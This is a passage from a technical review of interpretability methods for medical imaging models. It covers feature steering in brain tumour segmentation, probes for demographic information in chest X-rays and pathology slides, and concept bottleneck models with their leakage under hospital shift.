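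Applying the childhood model to adults is a better test of the features, because amplifying them helps only if they are active in the right places. Adding a constant raised oedema recall from 35.3 to 48.5 per cent. But oedema Dice rose by only 4.1 points and the scores for the two other tumour regions fell by 4.5 and 5.0, so the average over the three regions fell slightly. Multiplying the activations instead raised the average by 1 point.

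These figures probably also overstate what a hospital could achieve. The researchers tried strengths from −100 to 100, and the best setting depended on the direction. They acknowledge that a hospital would have no Dice scores to tune against, and say they varied the strength only for analysis. They suggest choosing it based on the model's uncertainty, the stability of its outlines or the predicted size of the tumour, but report no results from doing so. Until someone fixes the strength in advance and tests it on new patients, 74.2 per cent is best treated as an upper estimate.

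### Repairs within one group

Steering also helped when the population stayed the same. In each glioma cohort, Ahmed and colleagues took the 60 cases with the lowest scores and amplified their most active features. Mean Dice rose from 25.3 to 43.0 per cent in adults, from 58.8 to 62.0 in children and from 59.2 to 63.8 in African patients. Most of the features that helped were background features, and amplifying them removed tumour regions that the model had drawn by mistake.

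The largest gain came in adults, the group with the most training data, so repairing a failure by steering is no evidence that a population difference caused it. The researchers also did not report how amplifying random features affected these 60 cases, and when a model's outline is already very poor, a random change may be more likely to improve it than to make it worse.

The reported gain for oedema in adults was smaller. Among 2,844 cases with an oedema Dice below 50 per cent, steering recovered 1,344. The cohort has only 1,251 scans, so these cases must be individual image slices, and many could come from the same few patients. The reported rise in the average from 65.8 to 69.1 per cent cannot describe these cases, since they all started below 50. Suppression worked best where the model had marked too much oedema and amplification where it had marked too little, so a hospital would have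 to know which error the model had made before choosing between them.

### SegFormer and U-Net

Ahmed and colleagues also trained U-Net, a convolutional network for segmentation, and compared its features with SegFormer's on 100 adult cases. They classed each feature as tumour, background or boundary. Tumour features accounted for 28.8 per cent of the activity in SegFormer and 2.8 per cent in U-Net.

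The researchers compared categories of features and did not match individual features across the two architectures. U-Net might have a counterpart for every SegFormer tumour feature but activate it less, or it might have no counterparts. The choice of layer could also explain much of the gap. In the SegFormer trained on children's scans, early layers responded to the whole brain and late layers to the tumour. A middle layer of U-Net may correspond to an earlier stage in this shift from brain to tumour. U-Net also passes detail from its early layers directly to its later ones, so a middle layer need not carry everything the model uses to outline a tumour.

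The automatic names add some uncertainty. The researchers named each feature by looking at the images that activated it most and measuring where in the brain it was active and how that activation overlapped with regions outlined by experts. A background feature that consistently switches off inside tumours would therefore not count as a tumour feature, although a model could use it to find tumours.

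### Other comparisons between cohorts

Diana-Albelda, Alcover-Couso and colleagues (*How SAM Perceives Different mp-MRI Brain Tumor Domains?*, 2024) used the same three glioma cohorts with a more controlled starting point. They adapted one copy of the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, to 1,251 adult gliomas and another to 1,000 meningiomas, which are tumours of the membranes around the brain. Both copies started from SAM's published weights, except for a new first layer that accepted four kinds of MRI image.

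The version trained on meningioma had a Dice score of 65.6 per cent on childhood glioma, compared with 50.7 per cent for the version trained on adult glioma, even though adult glioma is the more similar disease. But when the researchers trained on adult glioma with one kind of MRI image instead of four, the score on childhood glioma was also about 65.6 per cent. The input mattered as much as the patient group here, and it could affect a comparison of features in the same way.

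In a two-dimensional plot, SAM's embeddings formed a separate cluster for each tumour cohort. This is consistent with *Med-SegLens*, in which adults and children shared 58.9 per cent of features, since whole embeddings can separate while most features stay the same. Differences in scanners and tumour types could also have produced the clusters. But the SAM study's two training cohorts are similar in size, so its design would suit a comparison of dictionaries without the large imbalance between 1,251 scans and 60.

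Another approach keeps the model and the dictionary fixed, so features don't need to be matched. *GeoSAE* (2026) trained an SAE on a brain MRI foundation model with scans from ADNI, a North American study of Alzheimer's disease, and applied it unchanged to AIBL, an Australian one. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature's activation was associated with diagnosis after adjusting for age. These associations were very similar in the two cohorts, with a correlation of 0.89 across features. The correlation for associations with age itself was 0.84.

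This is better evidence of stable meaning than any result in *Med-SegLens*, because each feature is the same in both cohorts and the researchers compared it with an outside measure. But it does not show that the same cut-off works in both places, because a feature could fire twice as strongly on every Australian scan and still have the same correlation with diagnosis. Both cohorts also come from research on Alzheimer's disease, so they differ much less than adults and children do.

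In *GeoSAE*, 26 of the 161 features tested were associated with taking memantine, an Alzheimer's drug. Patients who take it may have more advanced disease, so a feature that seems to represent a type of brain shrinkage could partly reflect who receives treatment, which might differ in another country. Between 11 and 29 features per layer were associated with the scanner's manufacturer, mostly in layers 10 to 12, which is one reason the study used layer 9.

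The same design could work for children's chest X-rays. *From Adults to Children* (2026) tests how well foundation models trained for adult films classify children's films, using the collections VinDr-CXR and PediCXR. The researchers excluded findings without a counterpart in the other collection, which left only five labels. For those five, someone could apply the same encoder and dictionary to both collections and measure each feature's sensitivity and false-positive rate in adults and children. For the other findings, the labels can't show whether a feature has kept its meaning.

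## Tests for demographic information

The brain MRI studies looked for differences between groups by comparing models trained on different patients. Another approach is to test whether a patient's group can be predicted from an image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race from chest X-rays. The networks identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on X-ray collections from other hospitals. Radiologists generally assume that they cannot identify a patient's race from these images themselves. Self-reported race is a social category and is only loosely related to genetic ancestry.

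Those networks learned from race labels. To find out whether an encoder trained for another purpose also records race, researchers freeze it and train a probe to predict race from the embeddings. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, did this with linear probes for 15,000 patients from CheXpert. The table gives the AUROC for each attribute:

| Encoder | Trained on | Age group | Race | Sex |
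|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical images with captions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | General images | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | Chest X-rays | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

RAD-DINO's training images included CheXpert, which may have raised its scores. But DINOv2, a general-purpose encoder, still encodes sex almost perfectly. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a chest X-ray model's embeddings predicted demographic attributes more accurately than three experienced radiologists did from the same X-rays.

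A high probe score shows that the embedding contains demographic information, but not that a single feature carries it, that the model uses it for diagnosis, or that it comes from biology.

### One feature or many

If 100 independent features are each 0.2 standard deviations more active in men than in women, any one of them predicts sex with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than guessing. A probe that adds up all 100 reaches 0.92. None of these features could fairly be labelled "male", and masking ten of them only lowers the probe's AUROC to 0.91. A probe on another encoder could reach the same score by relying mostly on a single feature for breast tissue.

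The best example of this contrast comes from everyday photographs. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied a version of CLIP with 384 attention heads, which combine information from different patches of an image. They used it to classify photographs of people by occupation, and it labelled 78 per cent of the female doctors as nurses, compared with 39 per cent of the male doctors.

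The researchers then replaced the output of four heads with its average over all the photographs, so that these heads no longer responded to the individual image. The share of female doctors labelled as nurses fell to 55 per cent. One head in the last layer accounted for most of the change, since replacing its output alone brought the figure down to 61 per cent. Across all occupations, replacing the output of the four heads reduced a standard measure of gender bias from 0.381 to 0.362, while doing the same to random heads from the same layers left it unchanged. However, CLIP also recognised fewer of the actual nurses after the correction.

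For age, the same method found three heads, but replacing their output only lowered the measure from 0.224 to 0.222. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age bias more diffusely than gender bias, but acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding age heads. There was also less age bias to remove, since it was statistically significant in 7 of 42 occupations, compared with 19 for gender. The result is weak evidence about how an encoder stores sex or age from an X-ray, because a photograph of a doctor shows clothing, hair and a face, which an X-ray does not.

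Askari and Golnari mathematically altered chest X-ray embeddings to erase the age, race and sex information that a linear classifier can use. In RAD-DINO embeddings, this lowered the linear probe's AUROC for sex from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network trained on the same altered embeddings still scored 0.994. Masking the few SAE features that correlate most with sex would therefore probably leave most of the information about sex in place.

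### Whether the diagnosis uses it

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why a successful probe can't answer this. They trained networks to detect disease on CheXpert films, froze them, and trained a new output layer to predict race. They did the same with two networks that had never seen a medical image. These are the AUROCs for identifying Black patients:

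| Frozen network | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Disease detection, all patients | 0.78 |
| Disease detection, White patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network scores the same as the disease detection network, even though it cannot have learned to use race in diagnosing chest disease. Many general image properties, such as edges and textures, help predict race once a new layer is trained to combine them. Glocker and colleagues compare the probe to a diagnostic test with perfect sensitivity and unknown specificity. A negative result would be informative, but a positive result is only weak evidence that a network uses race to detect disease.

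A more direct approach is to remove an attribute and see whether diagnosis suffers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, a different group from the one behind PICASSO, tried this for 24 patient attributes on MIMIC-CXR. For each attribute, they subtracted the part of the embedding that a linear model could predict from it, then retrained linear classifiers for ten chest findings. The results are averages over six encoders:

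| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Loss of AUROC for findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict and among the least useful for diagnosis. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding explained about half of the variation in the losses from removing it, while the choice of encoder explained almost none. Heart failure tops the list because it often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, so removing it also removes part of what the classifiers are supposed to detect.

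Kim and colleagues retrained the classifiers, so their results measure how accurate diagnosis can be without an attribute. The results don't show whether the original classifier relied on that attribute, since a retrained classifier may use other information instead. Their method also removed only linearly encoded information, and a neural network could still predict sex from the altered embeddings with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91.

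### Biology, equipment or the choice of patients

Gichoya and colleagues tested whether other differences between patients could explain the networks' race predictions. Body mass index predicted race with an AUROC of 0.55, and diagnoses reached 0.61 at most. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65, far below the 0.95 or more that the networks achieved from the images. No single part of the film was essential, since in most cases a network given only one-ninth of it did almost as well as one given the whole film. The networks also remained accurate when trained on films from one type of equipment or one hospital location.

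They concluded that such proxies do not explain the result, but some of their measures were crude. Body mass index, for example, does not describe where fat and muscle lie. One of their own results is also evidence against the conclusion, because the AUROC was only 0.75 when they trained on data with equal disease distributions. Equalising usually means discarding films, though, so a smaller training set could account for part of that drop.

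A single hospital can also take films in different ways. In MIMIC-CXR, 60 per cent of the films come from portable machines, which are used at the bedside. If patients of one race need bedside films more often, the type of film gives some information about race. Lotter (2024) found that acquisition settings contribute to race prediction from chest X-rays. This is compatible with the single-equipment results, because settings can be one of several sources of information about race.

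In ultrasound videos of the heart, race prediction looks more like a shortcut. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models predicting age and sex worked across institutions, while models predicting race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The study attributes the race predictions to known confounders, which are other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Age and sex have well-documented effects on the heart's structure, so biology more easily explains why those models worked at a new institution.

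### A map of 1.3 million tissue slides

*Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind in pathology. It covers 1,302,440 slides from 257,322 patients of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York. The researchers embedded patches of each slide with a frozen encoder and trained a classifier that gives some patches more weight than others. This classifier is more flexible than a linear probe, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for chest X-rays.

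| | Sex | Age group | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC over organs | 0.828 | 0.733 | 0.662 |
| Lowest and highest organ | 0.594–0.970 | 0.545–0.882 | 0.526–0.793 |
| Organ with the highest score | Stomach | Breast | Skin |
| Mean after balancing the groups in training | 0.822 | 0.726 | 0.644 |

A classifier could achieve some of this by recognising diseases that are more common in one group. For example, patients aged 20 to 34 accounted for 10 per cent of the breast cases but 30 per cent of a group that was mostly fibroadenomas (benign lumps). Chen and colleagues therefore sorted cases by the wording of their diagnoses and calculated the AUROC within each group of similar diagnoses. The AUROC fell by only 0.022 for age, 0.012 for race and 0.010 for sex.

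They also trained new classifiers on small sets of cases with similar diagnoses, then repeated the procedure with randomly assembled sets. For sex, the mean AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.702 with random sets and to 0.697 with matched sets, so nearly all of the drop came from training on small sets, not from matching the diagnoses. For race, the AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.607 with random sets and to 0.594 with matched sets.

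The matching was rough because only ten groups covered all 46,145 breast cases. The group for invasive cancer therefore contains many types and grades, which may differ with age. The researchers also divided the data by case and not by patient, so someone with two biopsies could be in both the training and the test data. This might make age look easier to predict than it is.

Mount Sinai stains and scans its slides centrally, so differences between scanners are an unlikely explanation. The researchers propose other explanations but have not tested them. In skin, the classifier might respond to pigment, or dermatologists might biopsy different conditions in different groups. In breast tissue, the classifier might respond to the milk-producing lobules, which shrink with age. An SAE trained on the same embeddings could help test the pigment explanation. If masking its pigment features made race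 much harder to predict from skin, that would support the explanation, though pathologists would have to confirm that the features represent pigment.

### What "vulnerability" means in the chest X-ray study

Askari and Golnari asked whether patients whose demographics are easy to read from an embedding are also more vulnerable to a loss of privacy. They call a patient vulnerable if someone can tell from a classifier's output that the patient's films were in its training data.

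To measure this, they trained 200 diagnostic classifiers on frozen embeddings, each on a random half of 10,500 patients. Every patient was thus in the training data of 100 classifiers and absent from that of the other 100. Each film received a score for how confidently correct a classifier's predictions were. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of this score over the classifiers trained with or without the film, its vulnerability is

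$$\theta=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result can be read as an AUROC for telling the two sets of classifiers apart. If a film scores 2.0 on average with classifiers that trained on it and 1.5 with the others, and both standard deviations are 0.5, then $\theta$ is 0.76. A patient's vulnerability is the highest value among their films.

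The researchers compared patients' vulnerability with the probability that a probe gave to their true age group, race or sex. In 72 comparisons on CheXpert, the correlation stayed between -0.035 and 0.035 after they adjusted for factors such as the number of films. On NIH films, the only clear associations were for age in the classifiers trained longest, where patients whose age was easier for the probe to predict were slightly less vulnerable.

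Erasing demographic information made no real difference to how easily training patients could be identified, probably because thousands of patients share an age group or a sex, so knowing it does little to single out one of them. Patients' vulnerability to identification depends on how much a classifier memorises about individuals. With RAD-DINO embeddings, the overall AUROC for identifying training patients was 0.694 for a linear classifier and 0.907 for a small neural network trained for 30 passes through the data. When trained for only five passes, the same network also scored 0.694, with no loss of diagnostic accuracy. Patients with many findings, rare findings or few similar patients in the data tended to be more vulnerable.

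### A feature that fits one group better than another

A feature's name can be wrong for some patients even if no feature in the dictionary represents age, sex or race. The disease may look different between groups, as brain tumours do in children and adults. A large body may hide a faint finding. One group may be scanned on older machines. Normal ageing can resemble disease.

For example, suppose researchers name a brain MRI feature "Alzheimer's shrinkage", but it actually responds to the size of the brain's ventricles. These enlarge in Alzheimer's disease and also in healthy old age. With 500 patients in each age group, the invented results might be:

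| | Under 70 | Over 80 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with Alzheimer's | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Feature fires on them (sensitivity) | 60 (60%) | 95 (95%) | 155 (78%) |
| Patients without Alzheimer's | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Feature fires on them | 12 (3%) | 160 (40%) | 172 (22%) |
| Firings that are correct | 83% | 37% | 47% |

The pooled sensitivity of 78 per cent describes neither group. An auditor who checked only sensitivity by age would conclude that the feature works best in the oldest patients, although nearly two-thirds of its firings in that group are wrong. At a clinic that sees mainly people over 80, the label would usually be wrong when it appeared. Masking an "age" feature would not help, because this one would still respond to the ventricles in the same way. A higher cut-off for older patients would reduce false alarms but miss more cases of the disease.

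Glocker and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in a real classifier for pleural effusion that used the same cut-off for all patients. On CheXpert, its sensitivity was 77 per cent in White patients and 71 per cent in Black patients, and its false-positive rate was 21 and 16 per cent respectively. Both rates were lower in Black patients, as if the cut-off had been stricter for them.

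The researchers then resampled the test films so that the racial groups had similar ages and the same prevalence of disease. Sensitivity was still 78 per cent for White patients and 72 per cent for Black patients, and the AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.85. The classifier was therefore somewhat worse at finding effusions in Black patients even after resampling. But for the label "no finding", the differences on CheXpert mostly disappeared, which suggests that they came from the mix of patients in the test set.

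These figures describe a classifier's output, and a single SAE feature may differ more or less between groups than the classifier does. Researchers can link MIMIC-CXR to records of age, sex and race, so they could calculate both rates by group for the features of SAE-Rad or MAIRA-2. They would need enough cases in each group. For example, the CheXpert test set has 897 films of effusions in Black patients, which leaves the sensitivity for that group uncertain by about 3 percentage points either way.

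### Corrections that may not reach the next hospital

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that corrections that close gaps between groups at one hospital may not close them at another. Two later studies reached different conclusions about whether removing demographic information helps even within one collection.

Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis, the rate at which a classifier labels films with disease as "no finding". On CheXpert, the rate was higher for patients under 40 than for those aged 60 to 80. Erasing age, race and sex from the embeddings reduced this gap from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points with BiomedCLIP and from 13.6 to 10.1 with RAD-DINO. The evidence for a smaller gap between Black and White patients was inconclusive. These results may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test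 patients' data to fit the erasure.

On MIMIC-CXR, Kim and colleagues found that removing race from the embeddings barely narrowed the average gap between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing age together with two heart conditions did not narrow the gaps by age or sex.

Much of the disagreement may arise because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared the AUROC in each group. If erasure lowered every young patient's "no finding" score equally, the AUROC for young patients would stay the same, but fewer of those with disease would score above the cut-off for "no finding", so underdiagnosis would fall. Erasure could thus correct for a misplaced cut-off without making disease easier to recognise. A developer could get a similar result by adjusting the cut-off for each group, but would then need to know each patient's group.

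Neither study tested whether a correction fitted at one hospital works at another. Askari and Golnari did measure the gaps before correction on NIH films, where patients aged 40 to 60 had an underdiagnosis rate 5.7 to 9.8 points higher than those aged 60 to 80. The gap between the same age groups was similar on CheXpert, at 6.9 to 8.6 points. Applying the CheXpert erasure to the NIH films without refitting it would show whether the correction also works there.

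## Tests of concepts that humans named in advance

In the earlier sections, researchers trained a model and then named its features from the images that activated them. They can also choose a clinical concept first, collect labelled examples, and either look for the concept inside a trained model or train a model to report it. This avoids inventing a name to fit a few images, but it doesn't guarantee that a score for the concept will still measure it at another hospital.

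### A direction for a chosen concept

A concept activation vector is a direction in embedding space that separates images with a concept from images without it. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to find one. Researchers can train a linear classifier on the two sets of embeddings and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary, or subtract the average embedding of the images without the concept from the average of those with it.

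To find out whether a prediction depends on the concept, they move the embedding $z$ a tiny step along the direction $v$, scaled to length 1, and see how fast the model's output $h$ changes. This is the directional derivative:

$$S = \lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h(z+\epsilon v)-h(z)}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(z)\cdot v$$

The test result depends on the example images. Suppose films with an effusion have an average embedding of (2, 1) and films without one have an average of (0, 1). The concept's direction is then (1, 0). If the model's output rises by 0.5 per unit of the embedding's first number and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second, the sensitivity is 0.5, and effusion appears to raise the prediction. In a second set of examples, the films with an effusion might be taken mostly at the bedside, which also raises the second number, giving averages of (2, 3) and (0, 1). The direction is then (0.71,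 0.71) and the sensitivity is zero, so effusion appears to have no effect on the prediction even though the model is the same.

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found much larger differences in a network that classifies everyday scenes. For each of 32 concepts, such as "ceiling" and "rock", they learned one direction from each of two photograph collections. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078. Some of this difference may be sampling noise, and comparing directions learned from two random halves of one collection would show how much. Two nearly perpendicular directions can also both detect a concept if the embedding holds redundant information about it. But the sensitivity formula uses the exact direction,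 so it can produce a different result for each.

Naming units afterwards has the same weakness. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 of the network's neurons using each collection in turn, and 60 got very different names. One was named "pool table" using the first collection and "horse" using the second.

To make positive examples for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, Corbetta and colleagues pasted patches containing a lesion onto healthy retinal images. They pasted healthy patches to make the negative examples, so the two sets differ mainly in the lesion. During training, they used the concept directions learned from these sets to steer a network towards the chosen concepts, and they report better classification on images from outside the training distribution. A similar set of chest X-rays, with drains pasted into both the positive and the negative examples, could help separate pneumothorax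 from the drains used to treat it.

### Training the model to report the concept

A concept bottleneck model first turns the image into a score for each named concept, then predicts the diagnosis from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard early example, a knee X-ray model that used 36,369 data points from a study of osteoarthritis. Radiologists had graded ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the model used its own estimates of these grades to predict the disease's severity on a four-level scale.

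Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the radiologists' concept grades. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

$$L_{\text{diagnosis}} + \lambda \sum_j L_{\text{concept } j}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with an accurate diagnosis.

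The bottleneck model predicted severity at least as accurately as an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 compared with 0.44. It also predicted the concepts more accurately than linear probes applied to the ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.53 compared with 0.68. This is good evidence that training a model to predict a concept measures it better than probing for it afterwards, at least on images from the same study.

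A clinician can also correct a concept score and let the model update its diagnosis, which researchers call an intervention. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted concepts with the radiologists' grades, the error in predicted severity fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with a very small $\lambda$, replacing the predictions with correct values made the diagnosis slightly worse, evidently because that model's scores contained information other than the concepts.

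### Leakage

Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form of it as a concept score $\hat C$ that contains more information about the diagnosis $Y$ than the true concept $C$ does:

$$I(\hat C;Y) > I(C;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A score can also leak information about other concepts on the list.

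*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this. During training, it can lower its error by encoding clues about spread in the score for tumour grade. According to the paper, the main causes of this leakage include an incomplete set of concepts, weak training on the concept labels, and concept representations that can hold too much information.

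A model can leak information and still score every concept correctly. In this invented example, a model scores films for effusion between 0 and 1 and predicts heart failure from that score alone. At hospital A, staff take bedside films of the sickest patients.

| Film at hospital A | Patients | Effusion score | Patients with heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, no effusion | 500 | 0.1 | 25 |
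| Bedside, no effusion | 200 | 0.4 | 160 |
| Standing, effusion | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| Bedside, effusion | 200 | 0.9 | 180 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model classifies effusion correctly on every film. For heart failure, it has learned a cut-off of 0.3, which gives the correct diagnosis for 875 of the 1,000 patients. A model given only the presence or absence of an effusion would be correct for 755. The extra 120 correct diagnoses come from the bedside films, which can be identified from the difference between scores of 0.1 and 0.4.

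Hospital B has the same mix of patients but takes all its films at the bedside. Every score is now 0.4 or 0.9. The model is still right about effusion on every film, but it predicts heart failure for everyone and is right for only 425 patients. An auditor who compared the effusion scores with a radiologist's readings would find nothing wrong.

A developer could detect the problem at hospital A by looking only at films without an effusion. Among these films, the score should be unrelated to heart failure, but 80 per cent of patients who score 0.4 have it, compared with 5 per cent of those who score 0.1. The same check among films with an effusion needs more care, because a larger effusion might legitimately get a higher score and also make heart failure more likely.

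Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would close this leak and give 755 correct diagnoses at both hospitals. Parisini and colleagues consider a model leak-free if it rounds its scores and learns the concepts separately from the diagnosis. Even then, an "effusion" detector might respond to something else that usually accompanies effusions, as with the chest drains.

### Correcting concepts under shift

In the example, a radiologist at hospital B who confirms "no effusion" sets the score to exactly 0, which removes the trace of the bedside film. If radiologists there confirm every film, correct diagnoses rise from 425 to 755. Doing the same at hospital A lowers them from 875 to 755, although each confirmation is true.

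In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) studied corrections under shift with real models, using pictures of birds, animals, faces and everyday objects. In their main test, they added black and white specks to the images. With a plain bottleneck, correcting all the concepts raised accuracy on noisy images to the level on clean ones, because each correction replaces a score with a fixed value. Newer models also pass extra information from the image to the diagnosis step, through long concept embeddings or a separate side path. That information remains after a correction, so noise still disturbs the prediction. The researchers call this leakage poisoning.

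The side path exists because concept lists are usually incomplete. On bird photographs with all 112 concepts, a plain bottleneck was about as accurate as an ordinary network (71.0 and 71.2 per cent). With a random quarter of the concepts, the bottleneck's accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent, compared with 71.4 for the ordinary network and 74.4 for a model with concept embeddings. A hospital may therefore have to choose between a model that doctors can reliably correct and one that is more accurate on familiar images.

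Their own model, MixCEM, tries to avoid the choice by using the extra information only when it seems safe. It represents each concept as

$$c = \bar c + (1-H(\hat p))\,r(x)$$

where $\bar c$ is a fixed embedding for the concept, $r(x)$ is the extra information from image $x$, and $H$ is the uncertainty of the predicted probability $\hat p$. At a probability of 0.5, $H$ is 1 and the extra information disappears. At 0.99, $H$ is 0.08 and nearly all of it remains. After corrections, MixCEM was clearly more accurate on noisy images than the other models with extra information. Specks tend to make a model uncertain, though, and a new scanner might make it confidently wrong, in which case the formula would let the misleading information through. None of the images were medical.

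A model's diagnosis step can also learn to compensate for errors in its concept values. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a bottleneck model for judging how glioblastoma responds to treatment, gives this as a known reason why correct concept values can make a prediction worse. Suppose a model measures every tumour as 5 millimetres too large, and the true threshold for progression is 20 millimetres. The diagnosis step learns a threshold of 25. The model measures a 22-millimetre tumour as 27 and correctly predicts progression. If a clinician corrects the measurement to 22, the model no longer predicts progression. The same mistake occurs without any correction at a hospital whose scans don't produce the 5-millimetre error. *TRACE* reduces the risk by randomly mixing true and predicted concepts during training.

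Clinicians will rarely correct every concept in a list. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show that correcting only some concepts can increase the error, and that this harm is associated with incomplete concept lists. A proposed guarantee against the harm requires that the side path hold all the information about the diagnosis that the concepts lack, and that each concept's information stay in its own score. They prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when the second condition holds exactly and the first holds almost exactly. Adding a training penalty for corrections that worsen the prediction substantially reduced the harm.

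### Concepts from medical literature

The largest reported gain for named concepts under domain shift comes from *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts* (Yang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024). A language model turned medical documents into questions such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" For chest X-rays, the researchers trained a classifier to answer each question, using answers taken from MIMIC-CXR reports as training labels. Their model, KnoBo, combined 150 of the classifiers' answers in one linear layer. A language model also suggested whether each concept should count for or against a diagnosis.

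They made the test deliberately extreme. In training, all the images of one class came from one group, such as one hospital, and all the images of the other class came from another. At test time they swapped the groups. There were five such tests for chest films and five for skin lesions, covering hospital, age, sex, race or skin colour, and body position or site. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, where guessing scores 50:

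| Model | Chest films, as in training | Chest films, swapped | Skin, as in training | Skin, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, fine-tuned | 96.7 | 17.0 | 95.6 | 47.6 |
| Linear classifier on a frozen encoder | 95.2 | 30.7 | 91.9 | 52.1 |
| Encoder trained on the concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9 | 55.1 | 88.9 | 59.1 |
| Concepts plus a side path | 95.2 | 30.6 | 92.2 | 52.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 86.0 | 70.5 |

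KnoBo did best on the swapped images, but on chest films most of its advantage did not require a bottleneck. An encoder trained on the same concept data reached 55.1 per cent with an ordinary classifier. The bottleneck seems to have helped more on skin images. The model with a side path did no better than the linear classifier, as one would expect if the side path carried the hospital signature. However, it also scored its concepts by a different method, which could explain part of the gap between it and KnoBo.

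The averages combine very different results. When the skin images came from different hospitals, KnoBo's accuracy on swapped images was 77.5 per cent, compared with 10.0 for the fine-tuned network. When the chest films came from NIH and CheXpert, the figures were 52.3 and 0.1. KnoBo avoided the fine-tuned network's almost complete reliance on the source of the film, but 52.3 per cent is barely better than guessing. These accuracies are for the final classification, so they don't show which concept scores stayed correct. On datasets without an artificial link between class and group, KnoBo scored 73.1 per cent on chest films, close to the linear classifier's 73.8. On skin images it scored 78.1, compared with 84.3 for the fine-tuned network.

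### Masking concepts with a few local images

In *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, He, Tang and colleagues (2025) adjust a trained bottleneck model for a new site. They record the mean and spread of each concept's scores for every diagnosis at the original site, then compare these with the scores of four or eight images per diagnosis from the new site. If a concept's scores vary too much for more than half of the diagnoses, they set its score to zero for all diagnoses. If a concept is normally present in a diagnosis but its scores for that diagnosis have become unstable, they double its score.

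Blood cells show why this might be necessary. The cytoplasm, the material around a cell's nucleus, is mostly blue in the home collection but pink in RaabinWBC, which used different staining and equipment. With one encoder, the model identified 99.8 per cent of the cells correctly at home and 37.4 per cent in RaabinWBC. Adjusting the concepts with four images per cell type raised accuracy in RaabinWBC to 55.0 per cent, but using eight images raised it only to 50.9 per cent. With a second encoder, the model started at 75.1 per cent in RaabinWBC and gained 1.0 point with four images, so both the accuracy before adjustment and the gain from it depended heavily on the encoder.

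Naming the concepts in advance and training on labels for them did not protect this model. Even with added clinical knowledge about which concepts matter for each cell type, the first encoder's accuracy on RaabinWBC was only 16.7 per cent before adjustment.

The gains on skin images were smaller. When a model trained on one collection was tested on another with more varied skin tones and less common diseases, accuracy rose from 65.7 to 70.3 per cent and the F1 score rose by 1.7 points. Fine-tuning the blood cell model on the same few images gave higher accuracy on RaabinWBC, 75.7 per cent, but reduced accuracy on images from the original source to 63.0 per cent. A hospital that only needs the model to work locally might accept that loss. However, He and colleagues warn that fine-tuning on diagnoses alone can damage the concept scores, so the model may become more accurate but give worse explanations.

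He and colleagues checked the adjusted concepts with heatmaps of selected images. They report no accuracy for individual concepts in the new collections, so the results don't show whether the remaining scores were right.

### The Mayo Clinic ultrasound study

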